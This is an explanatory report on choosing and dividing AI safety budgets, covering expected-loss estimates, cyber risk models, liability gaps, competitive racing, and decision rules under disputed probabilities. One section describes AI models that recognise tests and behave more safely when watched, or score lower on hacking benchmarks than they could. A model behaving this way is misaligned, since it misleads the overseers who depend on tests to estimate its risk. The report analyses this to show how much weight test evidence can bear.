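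How the organisers combine the answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose eight experts put the invented developer's failure probability at 0.2% and a ninth puts it at 20%. The median is 0.2%, which favours spending nothing, while the mean is 2.4%, which favours the $60 million package. The mean is the right average for calculating expected loss if each expert is equally likely to be right, but using it here lets one expert determine the budget. A later section covers how to choose when experts disagree this much.

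### Risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks

AI companies' safety policies have mostly relied on capability thresholds, which require certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Campos and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, object that such a policy never measures the risk, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are enough. They propose that developers first state how much risk is tolerable, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Developers would then use a risk model to translate that limit into test scores and required safeguards.

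Murray and colleagues, a team from SaferAI and other institutions, built nine such models for cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. Each model calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. As an invented example, if 20 groups each made 50 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. If AI raised each factor by half, the total would be about $51 million.

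The team first used incident reports and other threat data to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Even this was difficult, because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and victims often don't disclose successful ones. To estimate the chance of success, the team broke each attack into steps, such as gaining access and moving through the victim's network. They asked for the probability that each step would succeed given that the previous one had, which deals with part of the common-cause problem.

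Next they linked the factors to AI capability using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which are sets of hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. Experts estimated what each factor's value would become if an AI model could complete a given task. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms by moderately skilled criminals, had ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revised them. The team invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Finally, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, sampled a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. The results formed a distribution of yearly damage.

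The nine specialists did not have time to do this for every scenario. For the rest, the team used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. For the ransomware scenario overall, the humans' estimate of how much AI multiplies the risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

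The models put the risk with the best AI of October 2025 above the no-AI level in seven of the nine scenarios and below it in the other two, elite espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a flaw in the estimates. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates had, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and so lowered the average.

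The human estimates for ransomware had the opposite shape. At least three quarters of the sampled outcomes were below the average, which a few very bad ones pulled up. The spread also grew as the AI became more capable. Across the nine models, all four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty, so a better estimate of any one of them would not narrow the total much.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree, and the models seem well suited to that. Setting a budget requires more precision, because a tenfold disagreement about the failure probability can move the invented developer across two of the three points at which its best package changes. The models also cover only people misusing AI, so a developer worried about its own agents causing an accident would need different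 scenarios and would have even less history to base them on.

### Models that can recognise a test

An estimate based on tests assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. For ordinary software, realistic test inputs are enough to meet this assumption. The reactor software in Littlewood and Wright's case responded to sensor readings, so if the simulator's readings were realistic, the software would respond as it would in the reactor. A language model may also notice clues in its input that the situation is artificial, such as placeholder names, a company with only three files, or a task that resembles a published benchmark. If the model behaves more safely when it finds such clues, its failure probability is lower in tests than in use, and a series of tests without failures puts a bound only on the probability of failure in tests.

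In the worst case, a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, so only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence about its behaviour in use. If it recognises a share *d* of all tests, *n* clean tests count as only *n*(1 − *d*), and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/(*n*(1 − *d*)). With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them, 1 in 100 if it recognises 90%, and 1 in 10 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results is evidence of safety. Reducing the recognition rate from 99% to 90% would lower the bound as much as running ten times as many tests.

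But the developer does not know *d*. It can look for signs of recognition in what the model writes while it works, but a model may respond to a clue without mentioning it. The trials may not be independent either. If 3,000 tests run in the same artificial environment, one giveaway in that environment can affect all of them, just as one rare language defeated all the safeguards. Risk models built on benchmarks have a related weakness. If a model does worse on a hacking test than it could have, its score lowers the estimated risk without changing the real risk.

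Monitoring the model in real use avoids the problem, since there is no test to recognise. It also supplies the near misses that a precursor estimate needs. But a failure that monitoring doesn't catch in time does real damage, so a developer has to accept some of the risk it is trying to measure to collect this evidence.

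## How much a reduction in risk is worth

A safety budget depends on both the probability of a failure and the value placed on the loss. An AI company counts its own losses from an accident, but the loss to society also includes the harm to everyone else, so the best budget for the company can be very different from the best budget for society, even if the estimated probability is the same.

### The price of a small chance of death

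Governments often compare safety measures using the *value of a statistical life*, which comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use values of about $10 million or more. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, not to the certain death of one person.

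Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to the chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). If the risk falls within the next twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year each, which Jones puts at about 5% of GDP. This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

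Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks whether spending to reduce extinction risks is justified if he counts only people who are alive now and assumes that each cares only about their own future. Other writers have argued for such spending because trillions of future people might otherwise never exist. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that even a 1% risk justifies economically large measures, and that people don't have to put the probability at 90% before acting.

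### Jones's model

The model has one typical person, who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period of several years, a catastrophe happens with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. A survivor enjoys the rest of life, which has value *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))·β·*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing from consumption, and β is slightly below one because people value the future a little less than the present. The best choice satisfies *u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)·β·*V*. This is the marginal rule again, with wellbeing in place of dollars. The person keeps spending on safety until the last dollar adds as much to wellbeing by improving the chance of survival as it would through consumption.

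Jones rearranges the condition so that it gives *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a cautious figure of 0.01 for effectiveness and a risk of 1%. The value of remaining life is $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and 180 gives 1.8%, the share of income the person should spend on safety.

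This rough version treats effectiveness as fixed. In the full model, spending has diminishing returns and can remove only part of the risk. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total risk to 0.75%.

With these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Halving the starting risk reduces the share to 8.3%. If the person also cares about a future population as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5%. If the spending is much less effective, the share falls to 7.2%, because the money reduces the risk so little. The share also falls, to 12.5%, if the spending is much more effective, because less money is needed.

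These shares look too high on the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP, and this budget removes just two thirds of that risk.

The draft appears to compare ten years of benefits with one year of costs. Jones's test for whether to spend anything multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the years of spending (10), and the value of the removable risk in years of GDP (0.6). Spending is worthwhile if the product is above 1, and the baseline gives 3. But ten years of spending also cost ten times as much as one year. Counting all ten years of costs cancels the factor of 10 and reduces the product to 0.3, so the best budget is zero.

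Recalculated this way, the model gives a best share of zero in the baseline and in every variation Jones reports except the one that counts future people, where the share is about 5%. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best share is about 8% of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although their answers were not limited to the next ten years. The model still supports spending several percent of GDP for someone who accepts those estimates, but at a risk of 1% it does so only if future people count too.

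### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports the large shares by pointing to the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 1.3 million people in the United States, or roughly 0.3% of the population. People cut back their activity so much that the economy lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones reasons that if people gave up that much over a 0.3% risk of death, spending a similar amount to reduce an AI risk at least as large would not be extravagant.

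Jones acknowledges two limits to the comparison. The pandemic was fairly short, whereas spending on AI risk might have to continue for a decade or more. There is also little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In 2020, Jones and two other economists used a similar model, with an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, and estimated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

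The pandemic also differs from AI risk in that people knew they could reduce their risk by staying away from each other. Nobody knows of a measure against AI catastrophe that works as reliably. The 0.3% death rate occurred despite the precautions, so it does not measure how much risk the lost 4% of GDP removed. The comparison is good evidence that people will accept large economic losses to avoid a danger they can see, but much weaker evidence of how much a government should spend on a danger whose remedies are uncertain.

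### When nobody knows what a dollar removes

The main objection to Jones's calculation is that its figure for how much risk safety research removes is an assumption, because nobody has measured it.

Jones runs the model 10 million times with different values. The starting risk varies from 0% to 2%, and the removable part of it from none to all. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable part. The value of a life and the number of years also vary. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1% across these runs. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The zeros come from runs that combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

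Jones also tries two other sets of runs. Allowing the starting risk to be as high as 10% raises the average share to 20.7%, and giving weight to a future population as large as today's raises it to 18.4%. Both of these averages come from the same formula as the 15.8%, so they are probably too high for the same reason.

The simulations show how the answer changes with effectiveness, but they cannot establish which value is right. Jones treats every value in each range as equally likely, so in about half of the runs, spending a year's GDP eliminates more than half of the removable risk. A sceptic could reasonably put most of the weight on values near zero, which would lower the average.

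In slides from August 2025, Jones calls the calculation incomplete without knowing how effective mitigation is, and asks which strategies would work. One candidate is to slow AI development while investing in safety research. A research budget leaves out the harm of slowing down. In earlier work summarised in the slides, Jones found that if AI could halve death rates by curing diseases, even quite cautious people would accept a 25% chance that it killed everyone. Such people care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI, so for them a delay to useful medical AI also means more deaths.

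### Break-even analysis

*Break-even analysis* avoids having to estimate effectiveness in advance. The analyst works out how large a risk reduction would be needed for the measure to pay for itself, and then asks whether a reduction of that size is plausible. The smallest reduction that justifies the cost is

required fall in probability = cost of the measure ÷ size of the loss.

For the hypothetical developer facing a $10 billion accident, a $60 million package breaks even if it lowers the yearly failure probability by 0.6 percentage points. Under the original assumptions, it lowers the probability by 1.3 points, from 2% to 0.7%, so the package would still pay for itself if the actual reduction were half as large.

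RAND, a US research organisation, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a report published on 6 October 2025. The report examines what would have to be true for different approaches to preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to be worth their costs.

Jones's slides describe spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, as straightforward to justify. (For comparison, the rough estimate for Anthropic's safety computing was $360 million over six months.) With US GDP per person at $85,000, that share is about $283 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, one year of this spending breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by $283 ÷ $10 million, or about 1 in 35,000.

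Jones's baseline spending would miss that target, even though it sounds easy to meet. If a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the first $100 billion lowers it by about 1 in 87,000, which returns about 40 cents' worth of safety for each dollar. If the starting risk were 5% and the same proportions held, the reduction would be about 1 in 17,000, and each dollar would return about $2.

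Break-even analysis is most useful when the required reduction is clearly too large or clearly within reach. If a $60 million measure had to lower a 2% risk by three percentage points to break even, the company could reject it without estimating its effectiveness. A required reduction of 1 in 35,000 is harder to judge because nobody has a reliable sense of such small changes, and no test could detect one. When the potential loss is very large, the required reduction becomes so small that people can claim almost any proposal meets it, even a useless one. To choose between proposals, the analyst still has to estimate which would reduce the risk more.

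### Why a company's best budget is often below 37% of its expected loss

The 37% limit on a company's security budget comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). Let *v* be the probability of a breach with no extra spending and *L* the loss from a breach, so the expected loss is *vL*. *L* also includes the chance of an attack. Gordon and Loeb assume that security spending has diminishing returns, and that enough of it can bring the breach probability as close to zero as the firm likes.

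These assumptions don't produce the 37% limit by themselves. Gordon and Loeb derive it for two families of curves that satisfy them. In one family, the breach probability falls by the same percentage with each equal amount of spending, so that after spending *z* it is *v*·e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The marginal rule then requires

*k*·*vL*·e^(−*kz*) = 1, which gives *z* = ln(*k*·*vL*)/*k*.

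Now let *r* = *k*·*vL*. This is the amount of expected loss that the first dollar removes. Dividing the best budget by the expected loss gives

*z*/(*vL*) = ln(*r*)/*r*.

This fraction is zero when *r* is 1, rises to a maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, when *r* is e (about 2.72), and then falls. When *r* is below 1, the firm should spend nothing. The next table applies the formula to an expected loss of $200 million.

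| Expected loss removed by the first dollar | Best budget | Budget as a share of expected loss | Share of risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0 | 0% | 100% |
| $1.50 | $54 million | 27% | 67% |
| $2.72 | $74 million | 37% | 37% |
| $20.00 | $30 million | 15% | 5% |

The budget is small at the top of the table because protection is hardly worth buying there, and small at the bottom because protection works so well that a modest sum removes nearly all the risk.

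In Gordon and Loeb's other family, the probability after spending is *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure effectiveness. The largest possible share is then (β/(β + 1))^(β+1), which is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows. Two quite different curves lead to the same limit, which made the limit seem universal.

*On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) showed that the best budget can be as close as one likes to 50% of expected loss, even when all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions hold. Willemson started from a curve on which a fixed sum buys complete safety, then adjusted its tail to meet those conditions. Relaxing a technical condition on how smoothly the curve bends pushed the share towards 100%. At that extreme, risk falls in nearly a straight line until it reaches zero. If spending $190 million would remove a $200 million expected loss in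 this way, each dollar would remove about $1.05 of loss, so the firm should spend the full amount.

Hausken had earlier found counterexamples by dropping the assumption of diminishing returns. On one of Hausken's curves, the first dollars do little, later ones do much more, and returns diminish only after that. Safety research that yields little for years would follow such a curve. Large start-up costs have a similar effect. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises the best total budget as a share of expected loss, and that if the fixed cost is large enough, no spending is worthwhile.

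Very little evidence shows which curve is realistic. Willemson's later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses a study of Japanese firms and email viruses that seemed to support the constant-percentage curve. The researchers had compared that curve only with Gordon and Loeb's other family, so some third curve might have fitted better. Maryland Smith (2026), the business school where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, still presents 37% as a practical benchmark. It suggests that firms update their estimates of the probability, the loss and the effectiveness as they learn more, but this helps only if they also have roughly the right curve.

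Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophes. They assume that the firm judges a gamble only by its average result, which is unrealistic when one loss could destroy the firm. A firm that especially wants to avoid ruin should spend more than their formula gives. They also leave out attackers who change tactics when defences improve, and harm to outsiders. An AI developer should therefore not apply the 37% figure to an accident that could bankrupt the company or kill people.

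### When most of the loss falls on others

A company cannot lose more than it owns. If an accident does $10 billion of damage and the company is worth $1 billion, the other $9 billion falls on victims, insurers and taxpayers, even if a court holds the company fully liable.

The last row of the table illustrates the effect on the budget. Suppose the accident has a 2% yearly probability, so society's expected loss is $200 million, and roughly every $7 million of safety spending halves the remaining risk. The first dollar spent reduces that expected loss by $20. The best budget for society is $30 million, which leaves a yearly risk of 0.1%.

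The company's own expected loss is only $20 million, so the first dollar spent on safety research reduces it by $2. The company's best budget is about $7 million, which leaves a yearly risk of 1%. Because the company's loss would be a tenth of society's, its best budget is about three quarters smaller and leaves ten times as much risk. The company saves $23 million, but the added risk increases expected damage by $90 million, so society as a whole is $67 million worse off.

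The gap between the two budgets can exist even when the company is careful and accepts that the danger is real. Better risk estimates would not close it, because both budgets already use the correct probability. The company would need a reason to count other people's losses, such as a tax, a legal requirement or compulsory insurance for the full amount. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips that would pay for safety research.

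The same arithmetic is a reason to expect richer developers to spend more on safety, since they have more to lose. If the company's value grew from $1 billion to $5 billion, its best budget would rise from $7 million to $23 million and the remaining risk would fall to 0.2%. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related argument that firms and nations well prepared for recurring AI accidents could outperform those that are not, even those that won the initial race to develop the technology. Both arguments apply best to accidents that a company would survive and pay for. Wealth does not help if the loss far exceeds any company's value, and a company can also grow rich by moving faster than its rivals.

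### Whether outside research replaces the company's own

Governments and foundations can pay for safety research that companies will not fund. But if a company spends only as much as is best for itself, outside money may replace some of the company's spending instead of adding to it.

Suppose the $1 billion company plans to spend $7 million on safety work, and a foundation provides $5 million worth of the same work. The company then spends only $2 million. Total spending and the remaining 1% risk are unchanged, so the foundation has in effect given the company $5 million. If the foundation instead provides $15 million worth, the company spends nothing. The risk falls to about 0.45%, but nearly half of the foundation's money has replaced the company's.

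Research that makes the company's own work more effective has a different result. Suppose the foundation pays for a better testing method, so that every $7 million cuts the remaining risk to a quarter instead of a half. The company's best budget is still about $7 million, and the remaining risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. The company has no reason to cut back, because each dollar now does more. Outside funders who worry about displacement therefore have reason to prefer new methods, and work that no company would do, over additional staff for routine testing.

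Evidence from other fields suggests that public funding does not always displace private spending. ARI, an advocacy group that favours federal funding for AI safety, points to the US National Institutes of Health, whose spending on biotechnology increased the number of patents without crowding out private investment. This is weak evidence about how AI developers would respond, because biotechnology companies can sell what they build on public research, while an AI developer that receives free safety research may just have one less thing to pay for.

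### How competition changes the choice

So far the company has compared the cost of safety only with the cost of an accident. A company in a race also has to consider what it loses if a rival wins.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is often hard to separate from spending on product quality, since customers don't want a chatbot that invents refund policies or leaks their data. Fierce competition should therefore lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. The paper argues that companies nevertheless neglect research into rare catastrophes, and that pressure to dominate the market can override their long-term interests.

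Racing weakens the incentive to reduce risk when safety work takes time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a race model in which the developer with the highest score wins, and cutting safety raises a developer's score. The probability that the winner then causes a disaster depends on how much safety it kept.

In an invented example, two equally capable developers compete. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 98% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so its chance of a safe win is 49%. If one developer cuts safety, its chance of winning rises to 60% and its chance of avoiding disaster falls to 95%. Its chance of a safe win rises to 57%, so it has an incentive to cut, and so does its rival. Once both have cut, each is back to a 50% chance of winning, and its chance of a safe win is 47.5%, lower than when both were careful. The risk of disaster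 has risen from 2% to 5%.

The result depends on how much each developer would mind losing to the other. The model includes this as *enmity*, which measures how close a rival's safe win comes to being as bad as a disaster. A developer with no enmity values a rival's safe win as much as its own, so it would never cut safety in this example. With these numbers, a developer gains from cutting safety only if it values a rival's safe win at less than about 82% of its own. An AI company that believes its competitors are reckless or hostile may value their win at much less than that.

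Competition can also change how an industry divides its money between speed and safety without changing the total. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that when an industry splits into more competing firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed. A government that broke up a large AI developer could therefore reduce safety work even if the successor companies spent the same total. The result also suggests that adding money to a crowded industry need not raise the share that goes to safety.

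The same paper describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would hurt both. The firms can race forever only if the risk of disaster is low. A slower pace is harder to sustain when their capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither firm can see whether the other is keeping to it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the share of the disaster that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Making a company pay for the harm it causes deals with the harm to others but leaves the contest in place, so even a fully liable company may cut safety if it expects to lose everything by coming second.

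Agreements between companies could deal with the contest directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that AI developers coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. In the two-developer example, an agreement that kept both careful would raise each one's chance of a safe win from 47.5% to 49%. But either could raise its own chance to 57% by secretly breaking the agreement, so each would need a way to check what the other was doing.

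## Choosing and dividing a budget when the probabilities are disputed

Even a developer that has no rivals and counts every victim's losses as its own has to choose a budget while its experts disagree. Suppose the invented developer's experts can't settle whether the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident is 0.2%, 2% or 20%. The next table shows spending plus remaining expected loss for each package, in millions of dollars. *Regret* is a budget's total minus the lowest total of any budget at the same probability.

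| Budget | Total at 0.2% | Total at 2% | Total at 20% | Average total | Largest total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 740 | 2,000 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 32 | 140 | 1,220 | 464 | 1,220 | 570 |
| 60 | 67 | 130 | 760 | **319** | 760 | **110** |
| 150 | 155 | 200 | 650 | 335 | **650** | 135 |

The $60 million package has the lowest average and the smallest regret, but the $150 million package has the lowest total in the worst case.

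### Averaging over the cases

If the board gives the three cases equal weight, the middle budget costs $319 million on average and the large one $335 million. Each total rises linearly with the failure probability, so the average depends only on the mean probability, which is 7.4% here. The middle budget is best whenever the mean lies between 1.6% and 9%, so the experts only need to agree that it falls within that range.

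The usual objection is that nobody has grounds for the weights. Even equal weights, which look neutral, make the 20% case account for 90% of the expected loss, and a sceptic who finds that case absurd won't accept the result. The board can respond by checking whether the best budget changes as the weights vary. If it splits the remaining weight evenly between the two lower cases, the middle budget stays best for any weight on the 20% case from about 3% to 42%, so a board member who gives the pessimists a 5% chance of being right and one who gives them 40% would vote for the same budget.

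Advisers to Britain's energy system operator recommend this approach. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, propose that planners assign probabilities, vary them along with the costs and the list of cases, and look for a decision that remains the best, or close to it, under those changes. They rely on a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had assigned a probability to each case. The theorem doesn't determine which probabilities to assign. It does allow for aversion to ruin, which the simple dollar average in the table leaves out.

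### Planning for the worst case

A cautious board might compare only the largest total that each budget could lead to. It would then choose the large package, whose largest total is $650 million, compared with $760 million for the middle one. The board needs no probabilities to make this comparison, but in this example it chooses as if it were certain that the failure probability is 20%.

Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that the rule can also go badly wrong when one case is terrible whatever the developer does. Suppose someone adds a fourth case with an expected loss of $3 billion that none of the packages would reduce. The worst-case totals become $3 billion with no spending, $3.02 billion with the small budget, $3.06 billion with the middle one and $3.15 billion with the large one. A board that follows the rule would therefore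 spend nothing. This would save at least $20 million in the fourth case but give up more than $1.2 billion of protection in the 20% case.

### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret* avoids that mistake because it compares budgets within each case. In the hopeless case, the middle budget's regret is only its $60 million cost. Its largest regret therefore remains $110 million, and the board still chooses it.

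Planners like minimax regret for this reason and because they can apply it without defending any probabilities. Anderson and Zachary note that this matters when a public decision will make or lose money for particular firms, because officials want to avoid any suspicion of favouritism. Britain's electricity system operator has used the rule to choose network projects and to decide how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter.

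However, the result depends heavily on which cases the planners list, and the experts would still disagree about where that list should end. In the developer's table, the 2% case could move anywhere between 0.2% and 20% without changing the choice. But if the highest case moved from 20% to 23%, the regret from the middle budget would rise to $140 million and the board would buy the large package. If the board removed the 20% case as unrealistic, it would buy the small one.

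Anderson and Zachary found this in a real decision. For the winter of 2019–20, the operator considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, and the two most extreme of the 19 alone determined the answer. A government-appointed panel of experts later raised concerns about how extreme those two scenarios were. The practical effect may have been small that year. According to slides from a talk at Monash University, the original analysis recommended 47.79 gigawatts, and a more robust version built around the five main scenarios recommended 47.65, a difference of 0.3%.

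The board's choice can also depend on an option it rejects. Suppose a supplier offers the developer a $300 million package that leaves 15% of the risk. Its totals are $303 million, $330 million and $600 million, so its largest regret is $283 million and the board rejects it. But the offer lowers the best achievable total in the 20% case from $650 million to $600 million. This raises the middle budget's largest regret to $160 million, while that of the $150 million package stays at $135 million, so the board now buys the $150 million package. A supplier that wanted to sell that package could get this result by also offering the $300 million one.

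Kvekvetsia (2024) gives a similar example from energy planning, with three investments. The cheapest to build has by far the highest expected cost, but cutting its unit running cost from 14 to 11 switches the minimax regret choice from one of the other two investments to the other. The cut raises the first one's largest regret from 7 to 10, while the second one's stays at 8. The investment with the lowest expected cost doesn't change.

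Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any reasonably smooth rule based on regret either lets rejected options affect the choice or amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring regret against the median option in each case instead of the best one. With that change, the developer would choose the middle budget whether or not the $300 million package was on the list. Dent and colleagues call the objectivity of minimax regret "illusory" because planners still have to judge which cases to include.

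### Robust decision making

The developer is also unsure how well each package works, and a three-column table can't show how that uncertainty combines with uncertainty about the failure probability. *Robust decision making* handles many uncertainties together. Analysts test each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, identify the combinations in which it fails, and revise it to perform acceptably in as many combinations as possible.

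*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) describes how Lima's water utility, SEDAPAL, used the method to review a plan of 12 construction projects costing $2.3 billion, plus two further projects costing about $400 million. The utility defined success as meeting 90% of demand 90% of the time. Nobody could say how fast the city would grow or how climate change would affect its rivers, so the team built 300 combinations of demand and river flow. Yearly demand ranged from 730 million to 1,790 million cubic metres, and changes in river flow ranged from a 60% fall to a 90% rise. The team also considered whether three politically or legally difficult projects could go ahead, which doubled the number of futures to 600.

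A computer model simulated the water system in these futures, and the team worked out which set of projects suited each one. Projects that appeared in every set were worth building straight away. For the others, the team identified *signposts*, such as a certain level of demand or river flow, that the utility could use to decide when to build them.

Kalra and colleagues report that the utility could drop some projects, save 25% of the investment cost (more than $600 million) and postpone lower-priority work until it knew more. They also found that no combination of the projects would secure the supply in every future, so attention turned to reducing demand. The saving is the study team's own figure for avoided construction and doesn't show how the smaller plan performed afterwards. A later study, *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru*, notes that the review had covered only long-term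 trends and supply projects, so a plan that looked robust could still fail under conditions the review hadn't tested.

Suppose the invented developer accepts any budget whose total is within $120 million of the best available. The middle budget meets this standard at every failure probability from 0.2% to 21%. But if the middle package leaves 45% of the risk instead of 35%, and the failure probability is 20%, its total is $310 million above the large package's. The developer could buy the middle package and watch for that combination, using a signpost such as a set number of serious near misses that the new safeguards fail to stop. Someone must still use judgement to choose the $120 million limit and the range of assumptions.

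Dent and colleagues think grid planning is too well understood to need such methods. They would reserve the methods for problems with many branching futures, unforeseen events and probabilities on which the decision-makers can't agree. An AI developer's problem fits that description better than a grid operator's.

### Paying to find out first

The developer could also pay for research that settles the dispute. Under equal weights, it expects a total of $319 million if it chooses now. If it learned the true case first, it would spend nothing at 0.2%, buy the middle package at 2% and buy the large one at 20%. The expected totals would be $20 million, $130 million and $650 million, which average about $267 million. The value of information is therefore about $52 million, nearly the cost of the middle package.

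All of that value comes from the two cases where the answer would change the decision. Learning that the probability is 0.2% would save $47 million, and learning that it is 20% would save $110 million. If the experts were arguing over 2%, 4% and 8%, the middle package would be best in all three cases, so learning the answer would save nothing, even though the highest estimate is four times the lowest.

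Real studies give less than the full answer. A test that could show only whether the 20% case was true would be worth $45 million, because after a reassuring result the developer would buy the small package. If the test were wrong one time in five, it would be worth only about $19 million. Accuracy therefore matters more here than detail, and a developer should be wary of paying tens of millions for tests that the model might recognise as tests.

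These figures assume that the system causes no harm while the developer waits. If it is already in use, the expected loss with no safety spending is $740 million a year, or about $62 million a month. The middle package would reduce that to about $22 million a month, so each month without it adds about $40 million to the expected loss.

The developer can buy the middle package now, run the study at the same time, and upgrade for another $90 million if the answer turns out to be 20%. The study is then worth about $37 million instead of $52 million. The difference of roughly $16 million is what the developer would save on average by waiting and not buying a package that turns out to be unnecessary. Waiting costs $40 million a month, so it is worthwhile only if the answer arrives within about 12 days.

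The case for measuring first is much stronger before release. If the model stays switched off until the study ends, waiting costs the developer revenue but adds no accident risk from use. Lima's utility could similarly postpone some projects because it wouldn't need their water for years.

### Dividing the money among research lines

Once the board has set a total, the safety team has to divide it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) sorts AI safety research into four lines. Robustness research helps models withstand attacks and unusual situations, monitoring detects misuse and hidden behaviour, alignment makes the models themselves less hazardous, and systemic safety deals with wider problems such as malicious uses of AI.

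If the last dollar spent on monitoring removes $3 of expected loss and the last dollar spent on robustness removes $1, the team should move money to monitoring. It should continue until the last dollar in every budget line removes the same amount of expected loss. To find that point, the team needs to know how quickly returns diminish in each line.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Part 4* of a series on setting research priorities that returns in a field with many different problems tend to be logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit. Returns are similar for a single problem of unknown difficulty. If it is equally likely to need about $1 million, $10 million or $100 million, each tenfold increase in funding adds the same chance of solving it.

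Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that spending *R*ᵢ on line *i* removes an expected loss of *a*ᵢ·ln(*R*ᵢ) plus a constant. The last dollar spent on each line then removes *a*ᵢ/*R*ᵢ. Dividing the budget in proportion to *a*ᵢ makes this amount equal across lines.

Suppose each doubling of spending removes $30 million of expected loss in one line and $10 million in another. A $40 million budget should then give $30 million to the first and $10 million to the second. The last dollar in each line removes about $1.44 of expected loss, so the total budget could grow to about $58 million before the last dollar removed only $1. *R*ᵢ should include other people's spending on the same problems. If foundations had already put $20 million into the first line, the developer should add only $25 million to it and put $15 million into the second.

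The evidence for logarithmic returns comes from other fields. Cotton-Barratt cites new drug approvals in the United States, which grew roughly linearly while spending on drug research grew exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near its end, where they may be lower. One study found that in new fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors.

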